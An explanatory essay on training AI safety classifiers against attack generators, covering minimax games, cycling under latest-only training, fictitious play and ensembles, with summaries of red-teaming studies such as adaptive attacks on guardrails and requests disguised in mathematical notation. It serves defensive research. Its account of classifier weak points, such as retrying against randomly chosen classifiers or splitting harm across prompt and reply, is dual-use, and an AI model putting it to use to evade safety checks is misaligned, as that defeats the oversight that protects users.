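# Choosing which past attackers a safety classifier trains against

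## What game do a safety classifier and an attack generator play?

A safety classifier reads the text going into or out of an AI system and labels it as allowed or blocked. Engineers also call it a guard model or guardrail. It is usually a small language model with this single task, and it runs beside the much larger model that answers the user. Some newer classifiers also approve or reject an AI agent's actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, before they happen.

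In the simplest description, a classifier is a function that takes a piece of text and returns 0 or 1. Working systems are more complicated. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes one that checks the user's prompt, then checks the reply in batches, together with the prompt, while the main model is still writing. A first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more. The classifiers produce scores, and the developers choose the threshold above which an exchange counts as harmful.

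That threshold has to be set so that the classifier flags few exchanges, because harmless users vastly outnumber attackers. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. An earlier version had refused 0.38%, which they list as one reason it was hard to deploy. A classifier that can flag only one exchange in two thousand can't flag everything that might be an attack, so it matters a great deal which attacks it trains on.

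### Training against a generator

People can write attacks by hand, but they are slow. The alternative is to train a second model, the attack generator, to produce inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, built a guard model called DuoGuard this way. They started from about two million labelled examples of safe and unsafe text in four languages. One round of their training then goes as follows:

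1. The generator takes a labelled example and writes eight new versions of it in a chosen language, with instructions to keep the meaning on the same side of the safe/unsafe line.
2. The current classifier labels the new versions.
3. The versions it got wrong join the training set, and the classifier trains again from scratch on the enlarged set.
4. The generator trains on pairs of its own outputs, learning to prefer those that fooled the classifier to those that did not.

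The generator's reward in step 4 is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. This reward is large when the classifier is confidently wrong, and the classifier trains to make it small. The generator is therefore rewarded both for harmful text that passes as safe and for harmless text that looks dangerous. It is also penalized for drifting too far from the model it started as.

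### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

Learning to detect one attack often teaches a classifier little about the next, which is the problem with skipping the generator and training once on a large set of known attacks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed a guard model at the security company Sangfor through six updates, each aimed at a threat that the version then in use had missed. It scored the model by F1, which runs here from 0 to 100 and falls both when the classifier misses harmful text and when it blocks harmless text. On requests disguised in mathematical notation, the original model scored 57.95. Five updates against other threats raised that only to 68.67, and the sixth, which trained on the disguise itself, raised it to 97.00. On a category of political misinformation that the model had not previously trained on, the score rose from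 21.56 to 98.98 over two updates, with nearly all of the gain in the second, which targeted that category. These are the company's own figures for its own product, on tests it drew mostly from its own traffic, but the pattern across updates is still hard to explain unless the skills of detecting different attacks are largely separate.

A determined attacker also reacts. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that had no guardrail. Fixed, prewritten attacks succeeded against two frontier agents 0.1% and 0.2% of the time, while an attacker that adapted as it went along succeeded 66.3% and 73.9% of the time. Some of that gap is surely due to extra access and extra tries, since the adaptive attacker could also rewrite the user's incoming message and had five attempts instead of one. Even so, the near-zero rates for fixed attacks were a poor guide to what a less constrained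 attacker could do.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, and Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. Judging the two together cut the rate of serious breaches from about 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts by human testers. They still expect new attacks to keep coming.

### A separate classifier or a model that refuses

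A second way to keep harmful answers from users is to train the language model itself to refuse. Deployed products tend to use both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes layers of protection for its Astra model: refusals trained into the model, separate safety classifiers, and later analysis of traffic to catch what got through.

Much of the published evidence on training against changing attackers concerns models that refuse harmful requests. The defender in *MAGIC* (2026) is a language model that answers prompts an attacker has rewritten. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) has a similar set-up, in which the model learns from each successful attack to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave. The model also trains on harmless prompts so that it keeps answering them as it did before.

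The game is much the same whether the defender is a classifier or a model that refuses harmful requests, but three differences limit how far results carry over. First, a classifier's output can be checked against the known label of the input, while a refusing model produces free text, so another model has to judge whether the text was harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. Second, training a model to refuse can also make it less useful in general, because it uses the same weights to write code and answer medical questions. Third, a classifier can be retrained from a base model in every round, as Deng et al. and Ming et al. both do. This takes about six hours on eight GPUs for the 1.7-billion-parameter Sangfor model. Nobody could do that with a frontier language model, so a refusing model keeps the effects of its training in earlier rounds.

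Man and colleagues sit somewhere in between. Their guardrail is a separate model with fixed weights, and training rewrites the instructions it reads.

### The game in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the vocabulary of game theory. Attackers have three styles of attack, A1 to A3, and the defender can train three classifiers, C1 to C3. Each classifier has limited capacity, so becoming very good at blocking one style leaves it weak on another. The table gives the attack success rate for each pairing.

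| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

A *strategy* is one complete choice for one side, here an attack style i or a classifier j. Write M(i, j) for the success rate when the two meet:

M(2, 1) = 0.7

A game is *zero-sum* when one side's gain always equals the other's loss. If the attacker's payoff is the success rate and the defender's is its negative, then for every pairing

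payoff to attacker + payoff to defender = M(i, j) − M(i, j) = 0

(A real defender also pays for false positives, which the attacker may not care about, so actual goals are rarely exact opposites.)

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent:

best classifier against style i = the j that makes M(i, j) smallest
best style against classifier j = the i that makes M(i, j) largest

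C1 is the best response to A1 and limits A1's success rate to 10%. The attacker's best response to C1 is A2, which succeeds 70% of the time. C2 limits A2 to 10%, but A3 succeeds against C2 70% of the time. C3 stops A3 but loses to A1. Whichever single classifier the defender deploys, some style of attack succeeds 70% of the time.

The defender can do better by being unpredictable. A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over strategies, say y over the classifiers and x over the attack styles. The average success rate is then

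S(x, y) = the sum over all i and j of x(i) · y(j) · M(i, j)

The defender can pick one of the three classifiers at random for each request, with equal odds. Even an attacker who knows the odds can't know which classifier will be picked. Style A1 then succeeds (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 40% of the time. The rows for A2 and A3 contain the same three numbers, so those styles also succeed 40% of the time, as does any mix of the three.

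Nor can the defender get below that. If the attacker also mixes its styles equally, C1 lets through (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.4) / 3 = 40%, and so do C2 and C3. Neither side gains by changing its own mixture alone, and that is what makes the pair (x*, y*) of equal mixtures a *Nash equilibrium*:

S(x, y*) ≤ S(x*, y*) ≤ S(x*, y) for every x and every y

This game has only one equilibrium. If the defender mixes classifiers unevenly, at least one attack style succeeds more than 40% of the time. The defender can also choose a classifier that holds the success rate below 40% whenever the attacker mixes styles unevenly.

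The number 0.4 is the *minimax value* of the game, the lowest success rate the defender can guarantee whatever the attacker does:

v = min over y of max over x of S(x, y) = max over x of min over y of S(x, y)

The two expressions are equal by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which holds for every finite zero-sum game when both sides may mix. Without mixing, they can differ. Here, a defender who must openly commit to one classifier can guarantee only 0.7, while an attacker who must openly commit to one style can guarantee only 0.1.

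*Exploitability* measures how far a defender is from the best guarantee available:

exploitability of y = (max over x of S(x, y)) − v

Any single classifier has an exploitability of 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and the equal mixture has 0. A defender who chooses between C1 and C2 with a coin toss faces success rates of 25%, 40% and 55% from the three styles, so the exploitability is 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.15. These values are easy to calculate from a table of nine numbers, but nobody can list every attack on a real classifier, so any measured exploitability depends on how hard somebody searched for attacks.

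The example's 40% success rate deserves caution, partly because it assumes that only one classifier sees each request. If all three checked every request and any one could block it, no style would succeed more than 10% of the time, but false positives could rise to three times the rate of one classifier, and the computing bill would also grow. The 40% is also a rate per attempt. An attacker who could try five times, with a classifier drawn independently each time, would get through at least once in about 92% of cases.

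The classifier's limited capacity matters most. If a fourth classifier, C4, held all three styles to 10%, the defender would not need to randomize, and training would only have to find C4. Deng and colleagues prove their results for a classifier that can assign any probability to any text, and in that setting a single classifier can be the defender's half of an equilibrium. A network with half a billion parameters is not that flexible. How closely real guard models match the three-by-three table is an empirical question, but some evidence suggests the table is more than a toy example. When Man and colleagues played every saved attacker against every saved guardrail, on the tasks they had used for training, no single attacker was strongest against all the guardrails.

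### What a schedule decides

In the example, both sides can see the whole table. In training, they start with almost none of it and discover attack styles and classifiers by playing against opponents the developer chooses. The opponent-sampling schedule is the rule for choosing those opponents. It must specify which opponents are in the pool, how much weight each gets, how long each side trains, and which side moves first.

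The pool can hold past attackers or only their attacks. Man and colleagues keep every checkpoint of both sides, arguing that a guardrail which trains only against the latest attacker can reopen holes that earlier ones had exposed. Deng and colleagues keep no old generators, but their training set retains every text that ever fooled a classifier. *DACE* (2026) also replays earlier attacks to its defender, a model that refuses harmful requests, to prevent forgetting, defined as a later rise in those attacks' success rate. Storing texts takes few resources, but a stored attacker can write new attacks against a classifier it has not faced before.

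The weights on past opponents can range from everything on the newest one to equal shares for all of them, as in fictitious play. Man and colleagues fill in a table like the one above by experiment, solve it for the attacker's equilibrium mixture, and add a small equal share for every checkpoint so that no weight falls to zero. In the invented game, this method would give each style a third of the weight. Their table records only successful attacks, so a guardrail that rejects everything would get a perfect score. For this reason, they score every guardrail separately on harmless tasks.

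How close each side gets to a best response depends on how long it trains. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, a round consists of two training jobs for the attacker and then one for the defender. In each attacker job, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 kinds of harmful request and trains on the results in a single pass. The defender skips its turn if the round has produced fewer than four successful attacks. Such a short turn moves a model towards a best response but may still leave it far from one. A classifier that retrains from scratch on the full data set gets much closer.

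Who moves first depends on whether we mean the training run or a single exchange. In *MAGIC*, each side stays frozen while the other trains, and within an exchange the attacker always goes first because the defender responds to the attacker's prompt. Seeing the prompt does not reveal whether it is an attack, so moving second helps the defender less than it might seem. At deployment the order reverses, because the developer releases a classifier and attackers then study it for as long as they like. If that classifier is a single fixed model, the example's figure of 0.7 applies, however well the schedule balanced the attackers it trained against.

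## What happens when the classifier trains only against the newest attacker?

In latest-only training, the opponent pool holds a single attacker, the newest one. Game theorists call this procedure alternating best response. Each round has two steps:

1. The classifier c(t) stays frozen while the attacker trains a best response to it, a(t+1).
2. The new attacker stays frozen while the classifier trains a best response to it, c(t+1).

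The developer then throws away the old attacks and starts the next round from c(t+1). DuoGuard keeps its old attacks in the training set, so it isn't latest-only in this sense.

Starting from C1 in the three-by-three example, latest-only training goes like this:

| Round | Classifier at the start | Attacker's best response | Success rate | Classifier's best response | Success rate of the same attacker |
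|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 | A2 | 70% | C2 | 10% |
| 2 | C2 | A3 | 70% | C3 | 10% |
| 3 | C3 | A1 | 70% | C1 | 10% |

After three rounds the developer has C1 again, and round 4 repeats round 1. Stopping early doesn't help, since all three classifiers have an exploitability of 0.3. Protection against any one style weakens in stages. For example, A1 succeeds 10% of the time against C1, 40% against C2 and 70% against C3.

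A developer could easily miss the cycle. Testing each classifier against the attacker it has just trained on gives a reassuring 10% every time. Testing after the attacker's turn gives 70% every time, but the developer can't tell from that number alone whether old attacks have come back or new ones have appeared. New attacks are a real possibility, since attackers kept finding ways to beat Go programs that researchers had repeatedly retrained.

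### A robust classifier that training never settles on

The cycle in the table occurs because no single classifier is good against all three styles. But latest-only training may not settle down even when a good classifier exists. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen even with a very simple classifier.

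In their model, an input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, …, called features, and its label y is +1 or −1. For a safety classifier, +1 could mean harmful and −1 harmless. They assume that each feature xᵢ has an average of μᵢ in class +1 and −μᵢ in class −1, for some fixed μᵢ, and that the features are independent of one another once the label is known.

The classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total, w·x. Training minimizes

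loss = average of max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)) + (λ/2) · (sum of wᵢ²)

The first term is zero once an input's score is on the correct side by at least 1. The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

The attacker may move every feature of every input up or down by at most ε. It tries to maximize the classifier's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Like DuoGuard's generator, it disguises inputs of both classes. A feature is *robust* if |μᵢ| > ε. Otherwise it is *non-robust*, because the attacker can push the feature's average to zero, or past zero, where it points to the wrong class.

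A small made-up example shows what goes wrong. Suppose there are two features and no random variation, so every harmful input is (0.5, 0.1) and every harmless one is (−0.5, −0.1). Let ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.01. Only the feature with average 0.5 is robust.

Suppose the current classifier has weights w = (1, 2). Both are positive, so the attacker lowers both features of harmful inputs by 0.3, to (0.2, −0.2). Their score becomes 1 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.2, so every harmful input passes as harmless. By symmetry, the classifier also blocks every harmless input.

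In the attacked data, a low value of the non-robust feature now signals harm. The classifier's best response is therefore to flip the sign of that weight, giving w = (2.5, −2.5), which scores the attacked harmful inputs at exactly 1. The attacker then pushes the non-robust feature up instead. Harmful inputs become (0.2, 0.4), their score falls to −0.5, and the classifier again gets everything wrong. Its best response is now to return to its starting weights, w = (1, 2).

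The classifier w = (5, 0) would have withstood both attacks. It ignores the non-robust feature, and even the worst attack on the robust feature leaves harmful inputs with a score of 5 × 0.2 = 1. This classifier also forms a Nash equilibrium with an attack that lowers the robust feature by the full 0.3 but the non-robust feature by only 0.1, which reduces it to zero and leaves it with no information about the label.

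But every attack does equally badly against (5, 0), so the attacker has no particular reason to pick the one that keeps the classifier there. If the attacker leaves the non-robust feature alone, the classifier's best response is (4, 2), and the cycle resumes. Training only against the newest attacker can therefore move the classifier away from the equilibrium even after it gets there.

Balcan and colleagues prove the general versions of these claims. Whenever a non-robust feature has a positive weight, the next round makes that weight zero or negative, and a negative weight becomes zero or positive. The weights could still settle if these swings died out, so the researchers also consider data with one informative feature and many non-robust ones. If there are enough non-robust features and λ is large enough, the classifier never converges, because it always keeps a substantial share of its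 weight on those features and its total weight never shrinks to zero.

They also prove that every game of this kind has an equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, and that all equilibria share the same classifier. This classifier gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. A non-zero weight would increase the penalty on large weights without reducing the average loss, because the attacker can cancel whatever the feature contributes.

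### Letting the attack move with the classifier

Against a linear classifier, the worst attack has a simple formula: shift each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, in the direction that hurts the correct label. Balcan and colleagues put this formula directly into the loss, so that no separate attacker needs training:

loss = average of max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + ε · (sum of |wᵢ|)) + (λ/2) · (sum of wᵢ²)

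Optimal Adversarial Training changes the attack as soon as the classifier's weights change. Under latest-only training, the attack stays fixed while the classifier updates, so flipping the sign of a weight can lower the classifier's loss. In the invented example, a positive weight on the non-robust feature gains 0.1 per unit but loses 0.3, and for a negative weight both amounts are losses. Minimizing the Optimal Adversarial Training loss gives w = (5, 0).

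The paper's first experiment used about 2,000 features. One agreed with the label 70% of the time, and each of the others had an average of 0.01, below the attack budget of 0.02. After latest-only training, the classifier was right on 100% of unattacked inputs but couldn't guarantee the right answer under attack on any of them. Optimal Adversarial Training scored about 70% on both measures, as expected from relying on the one robust feature. The weights kept fluctuating even though, by the paper's formula, λ was too small for the non-convergence theorem to apply. The robust classifier was 30 points less accurate on unattacked inputs, which in a guard model would mean missed attacks and false positives on everyday traffic.

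The second experiment trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with an attacker that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was around 80% when the loss included the formula and 20% when the classifiers trained only against the newest attacker.

Both methods made five small updates to the weights in each round. When Balcan and colleagues cut this to one, the two methods were about equally robust. A second update lowered the robust accuracy of latest-only training by 10%, and a third by almost 20%, presumably because the classifier adapted further to an attack that was already out of date. Guard models trained to completion against a frozen generator may have the same problem, though the experiment only covers linear classifiers.

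Substituting the formula doesn't guarantee quick training either. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies a related linear problem and shows how to construct, for any number of training steps, a data set on which the loss under attack stays high throughout. These data sets also have one dominant feature and many small ones that the attacker can overwhelm.

### Does this carry over to deep classifiers?

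In *AT-Field* (AAAI 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues object that the features inside a deep classifier are related to one another, which breaks the independence assumption. They add that a formula for the worst attack is hard to find outside the linear case.

Both points are right, but they affect some results more than others. The proofs that an equilibrium exists, is unique and is robust all assume a linear model with independent features, so they don't show that the same holds for a guard model. The definition of a non-robust feature also considers only averages. A deep network could use a feature that has the same average in both classes but a different spread, and a small shift might not disguise that difference at all.

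The non-convergence result is more useful as a warning that latest-only training can fail even in an easy case, since a harder case gives no reason to expect success. Xu and colleagues argue that adversarial training of deep networks can cycle for a different reason. A network can process an attacked image of one class much like an ordinary image of another, and if the two are in different training batches, training on each batch partly reverses the effect of training on the other. Their proof assumes that two batches either agree or directly conflict, which needn't be true of a network with millions of weights. Putting similar images in the same batch did improve several measures of robustness in their tests, mostly by less than one percentage point.

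For text, the more practical problem is that no known formula gives the worst possible rewording of a harmful request. A developer has to search for one or train a generator to produce it, so the attack inevitably lags behind the classifier.

### Cycling and forgetting

When a classifier stops an attack in one round and lets it through a few rounds later, the cause may be cycling, which means that the best response has changed. In the three-by-three example, C2 does worse than C1 against A1 because it uses its limited capacity on A2. The cause may also be forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites the weights that an earlier skill depended on, even though the network had room to handle both attacks.

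*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports that image classifiers fine-tuned only on a new attack usually lost robustness to the previous one quickly. In one test, a classifier that could already withstand small pixel changes was trained to withstand warped images as well. Fine-tuning on whichever of the two attacks was worse for each image gave an average accuracy of 50.75% across the attacks, and the classifier was correct under both on 41.57% of images. These results were comparable to training from scratch. Another method of mixing in the old attack reached nearly the same average, 49.48%, but the classifier was correct under both attacks on only 29.69% of images, so how old attacks are mixed in also matters.

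To find out whether the problem is the classifier's training or its capacity, developers can train a fresh classifier of the same size on the old and new attacks together. If it stops both, the earlier classifier could have done so too. If it doesn't, the cause is probably limited capacity, though the training may have gone badly. In the three-by-three example, the best response to an equal mixture of A1 and A2 is C2, which still lets A1 through 40% of the time.

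Replaying old attacks during training is the natural remedy for forgetting, and developers can nearly always do it because they still have the attacks. But it doesn't help if the classifier lacks the capacity to handle every attack style at once. If C1, C2 and C3 are the only possible classifiers, then even training on all three styles together produces one that is weak against one of them.

Stopping that kind of cycling requires a more capable classifier or randomization. A bigger network might make possible a classifier like C4, which holds every style to 10%. But training only against the latest attacker might still not find it. C2 and C4 both allow 10% against A2 alone, so nothing in the training data favours C4. The two-feature instance has the same problem, since (5, 0) was available all along. Training on both attacks at once produces exactly (5, 0) in that instance, so replay can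 also end a cycle when a single robust classifier exists.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue for randomization in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*. They proved that their version of the game has no equilibrium if both sides are deterministic, and that some randomized classifier beats any deterministic one. In tests on small photographs, their randomized defence kept 55% accuracy under an adaptive attack, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. Balcan and colleagues found an equilibrium without randomization, but for an attacker with a different goal. Their linear model has the attacker alter every input, while the attacker in Pinot and colleagues leaves an input alone if it can't change the classifier's answer. Whether a developer needs to randomize can therefore depend on fine details of what the attacker wants.

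*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that picking a classifier at random is never worse under attack than always using the weakest one in the set. Averaging the classifiers' scores offers no such guarantee, and the paper constructs a case in which the average does worse than every member. A developer who wants a predictable system could instead fix several random draws in advance and take a majority vote, a method that *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses. The vote is itself a single, more complex classifier, so this method is a way of adding capacity.

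How often guard models forget older tactics is still unclear. *Peer Pressure* (2026) tested a finished guard against attackers saved at 25%, 50% and 100% of training, which succeeded 5.1%, 6.4% and 9.3% of the time, and concluded that the guard had not forgotten older tactics. The low rates are encouraging, but they may partly reflect that older attackers are usually weaker. Running the same old attacker against both earlier and later guards would give stronger evidence. *DARWIN* (2026) does this by testing every saved attacker against every saved guard.

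### Alternating rounds in early language-model work

Some of the first work to train language models in this way used a schedule close to latest-only. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained two seven-billion-parameter models, an attacker to rewrite harmful prompts and a defender to answer them safely. Training alternated between the two, starting with 200 steps for the defender and then 400 for the attacker. In each round, the defender trained only on prompts from the previous round's attacker. It kept its weights between rounds, and a penalty on moving far from its previous version stopped it from reaching a best response.

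The abstract's claim of convergence to a Nash equilibrium rests on a theorem about the average of all the versions from T rounds, whose distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Deploying that average would mean picking a saved version at random for each prompt, whereas the practical algorithm returns the last version. A bigger gap between theory and practice, as I read the proof, is that the theoretical defender can adjust its answer to each prompt without affecting its answers to any other.

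A real network has shared weights, so it lacks this freedom. By assuming the freedom, the theorem rules out cycling and forgetting by the defender.

The experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, using the same number of training steps. The table gives attack success rates on four test sets.

| Test set | Fixed prompts | Alternating rounds | Alternating rounds with a diversity reward |
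|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-teaming prompts | 10.89% | 9.27% | 4.54% |
| BeaverTails | 8.28% | 7.81% | 3.44% |
| ToxicChat | 24.06% | 21.88% | 14.37% |
| Salad-Bench jailbreaks | 16.67% | 15.36% | 10.42% |

Alternating rounds alone helped only a little. Most of the improvement came with a diversity bonus, which rewarded the attacker for writing prompts unlike any it had written before. Without it, the attacker tended to settle on a single pattern. But the bonus also steers the attacker away from old attacks, so the defender gets less practice against them, and real attackers can return to old methods. Since all four test sets were fixed, the results can't show whether the final defender had become weaker against the attackers of earlier rounds.

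Later systems tend to keep more of their history, as Man and colleagues do with their checkpoints. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes methods that carry information forward for both the attacker and the guard, including *DARWIN*, which builds up a pool of attack strategies while updating its guard. Other systems avoid retraining the weights. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) notes that updating weights requires another training run whenever the attacks or the base model change, so it stores what it learns from past attacks in a growing library of written policies instead.

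## When does training against the average of all past attackers work?

Latest-only training can cycle because each side trains against only the other's latest version and discards the rest. Fictitious play keeps every past opponent and weights them equally. George Brown proposed it in 1949 as an algorithm for solving zero-sum games. Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the two sides took turns in Brown's version, while nearly all later authors have them move simultaneously. Taking turns better matches a classifier and an attack generator, since developers often freeze one while training the other.

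Training starts from a classifier c(1). Round t then has two steps:

1. The attacker trains a best response to ȳ(t), the average of the classifiers c(1), …, c(t). The result is a(t).
2. The classifier trains a best response to x̄(t), the average of the attackers a(1), …, a(t). The result is c(t+1).

An average of classifiers here means a mixed strategy that uses each of them with equal probability. Nobody averages the networks' weights. Each new classifier moves the average by a smaller amount than the one before:

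ȳ(t+1) = t/(t+1) · ȳ(t) + 1/(t+1) · c(t+1)

The same rule updates x̄. After ten rounds the newest attacker has a tenth of the weight, and so does the first, however weak it was. (This is one reason to consider unequal weights.)

Starting from C1 in the three-by-three example, training goes like this:

| New model | Trains against | Attack success rate for each option |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | C1 | A1 10%, A2 70%, A3 40% |
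| C2 | A2 | C1 70%, C2 10%, C3 40% |
| A3 | C1 and C2 equally | A1 25%, A2 40%, A3 55% |
| C3 | A2 and A3 equally | C1 55%, C2 40%, C3 25% |

The developer now has C1, C2 and C3, whose equal mixture is the equilibrium that holds every attack to 40%. If training continues and ties go to the lowest number, A1 and C1 come next and the sequence repeats. The average moves away from the equilibrium and back, but less far each time. With m classifiers in the pool, the average's exploitability is zero when m is a multiple of three and 0.3/m otherwise.

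These are the same models in the same order as under latest-only training. A developer who had run that schedule, kept all three classifiers and picked among them at random would also have held every style to 40%, but only because the table is symmetric. Suppose A1 succeeded against C3 90% of the time instead of 70%. Latest-only training would still produce the three classifiers equally often, and A1 would succeed against their equal mixture (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 47% of the time. The equilibrium mixture uses C1, C2 and C3 with probabilities of about 39%, 33% and 27%, and holds every style to 42%. Fictitious play approaches this mixture because A1 remains the best response until C1 has enough extra weight to bring A1's success rate down to that of the other styles.

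### Robinson's theorem

At any point in training, the value v of the game lies between two numbers:

min over y of S(x̄(t), y) ≤ v ≤ max over x of S(x, ȳ(t))

The number on the left is the success rate of the average attacker against the classifier that best stops it. The number on the right is the success rate of the best attack on the average classifier. When the attacker pool holds A2 and A3 and the classifier pool holds C1 and C2, these numbers are 25% and 55%. Their difference, the *duality gap*, equals the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities.

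Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that both numbers approach v in every finite zero-sum game. This holds for any starting strategies and any way of breaking ties, whether the players take turns or move simultaneously. The exploitability of the average classifier therefore goes to zero.

Her proof works by induction on the size of the table. It cuts a long run into stretches of equal length and follows the accumulated gap, which is the duality gap times the number of rounds. In some stretches, at least one attack or classifier is never a best response. Play in such a stretch is the same as fictitious play on a smaller table without that option, where the theorem already holds, so the stretch adds very little to the accumulated gap. In any other stretch, every option is a best response at some moment. Their running totals must then end up close together, because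 a total can change by only a limited amount in a fixed number of rounds. This bounds the accumulated gap regardless of what happened earlier. Dividing by the growing number of rounds brings the duality gap down to zero.

The zero-sum condition matters. Lloyd Shapley constructed a non-zero-sum game with three strategies per player in which fictitious play never converges. The theorem also requires a finite number of strategies. Texts of limited length and networks with finite-precision weights meet this requirement, but there are so many of them that the theorem gives no useful estimate of how long training would take.

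### The average converges but the last classifier may not

Robinson's result applies to the average strategy, not the newest one. Berger notes that the newest strategy can converge only if it eventually stops changing, and that the players are then at an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The three-by-three game has no such equilibrium, so the newest strategy never converges. Even after three million rounds, some attack still beats the newest classifier 70% of the time.

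This is easy to miss when both sides move at the same time. The example becomes rock-paper-scissors if you subtract 0.4 from every entry, divide by 0.3 and relabel the classifiers. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence for that game. Each side plays its first strategy once, its second three times, its third five times, its first seven times, and so on. The run that ends at round 900 is 59 rounds long, so a developer who looked at the last fifty classifiers would find them identical and might well conclude that training had converged. But an attacker could still beat that classifier 70% of the time, whereas every attack style beats the average of all 900 classifiers less than 41% of the time.

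Even the average need not settle on one mixture when several are equally good. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games the average keeps moving, whatever rule breaks the ties. One of these games translates into two classifiers and three attacks. The first attack always beats the first classifier and never the second, the second attack does the reverse, and the third succeeds 75% of the time against either. All mixtures that use each classifier at least a quarter of the time then have the same worst case, a 75% attack success rate. Drifting among them does no harm in the limit, but a developer who waits for the proportions to stop changing may wait forever.

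### Deploying an average

The most literal way to deploy the average is to keep every classifier and pick one at random for each request. But the same harmless request might then be blocked once and allowed the next time, and attackers can retry until they get a weak classifier. A developer could instead run several of the classifiers on each request and average their scores (an ensemble), or train a single new network to reproduce the average score (distillation).

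Averaging scores is at least as good as randomizing when the loss is a convex function of the prediction. Suppose that T classifiers give probabilities p₁, …, p_T to the correct label of an input, and that the loss is L(p) = −log p, the quantity that DuoGuard's generator tries to increase. Jensen's inequality gives

L((p₁ + … + p_T) / T) ≤ (L(p₁) + … + L(p_T)) / T

The left side is the loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the expected loss of a randomly picked classifier. For example, if two classifiers give 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.69, and the random pick has an expected loss of 1.20. The inequality holds for every input, including any that an attacker chooses after studying the ensemble, so the ensemble's worst-case loss is no higher than the random pick's.

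The argument fails for a hard decision to allow or block, because the loss jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold and so isn't convex. Suppose three classifiers score a harmful text at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. A classifier picked at random lets the text through a third of the time. The average score is 0.43, so the ensemble always lets it through. If the scores are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, the ensemble always blocks the text, while a random pick lets it through two times in three. Attackers will look for texts of the first kind.

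Part of the guarantee still holds. With a threshold of 0.5, every wrong decision has a loss of at least 0.69. So if no attacker can push the ensemble's average loss above 0.1, none can get more than about 14% (0.1 / 0.69) of its texts past the threshold.

A distilled model takes the least compute to run of these options, but it has the same capacity limit as replay. If the network is too small to do better than C1, C2 or C3, distillation will only reproduce one of them.

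This is worthwhile only if the classifiers have different weaknesses. *Playing to Learn Better* (Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick, 2020) used three versions of a network that labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. One had trained only on clean text, and the other two had trained further on reviews with one or two altered characters. In a simulated repeated game, the defender chose among these classifiers but never changed them. The defender used fictitious play only to estimate how often the attacker used each strength of attack, by counting past occurrences.

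The estimates came close to the attacker's true mix within about six trials. But the classifier trained on text with two altered characters was the best, or within 0.3 percentage points of the best, on every kind of text. On two-character attacks, one of the two selection rules Dasgupta and colleagues tried had an accuracy of 80.6%, compared with 81.5% for always using that classifier. The reported benefit was in a score that also penalizes the defender for using more heavily trained classifiers. Since all three classifiers had the same architecture and had finished training, it isn't obvious why that penalty would apply at deployment.

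### Keeping the attacks instead of the attackers

A developer can carry out the classifier's half of fictitious play without storing any attackers, by adding each round's attacks to one growing data set. If round s contributed n(s) examples out of a total of N, then

average loss on the whole set = the sum over s of (n(s)/N) · (average loss on the examples from round s)

This is also the classifier's expected loss against an opponent that uses attacker s with probability n(s)/N, apart from sampling error. Training on the accumulated data therefore produces a best response to a mixture of past attackers, if training finds the minimum. The weights are equal, as fictitious play requires, only if every round contributes the same number of examples.

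In practice, the attackers' weights often won't be equal. DuoGuard adds only the texts that the current classifier got wrong, so it adds fewer as the classifier improves. If three rounds produced 1,000, 500 and 250 such texts, the first attacker would have 57% of the weight and the third 14%. A developer can correct this by giving each example a weight of 1/n(s), where n(s) is the number of examples from round s, or by drawing a round at random and then an example from it. Even then, the stored texts represent only the part of each attacker's output that fooled the classifier in that round. DuoGuard's two million original examples also stay in the data, where they act as one more fixed opponent.

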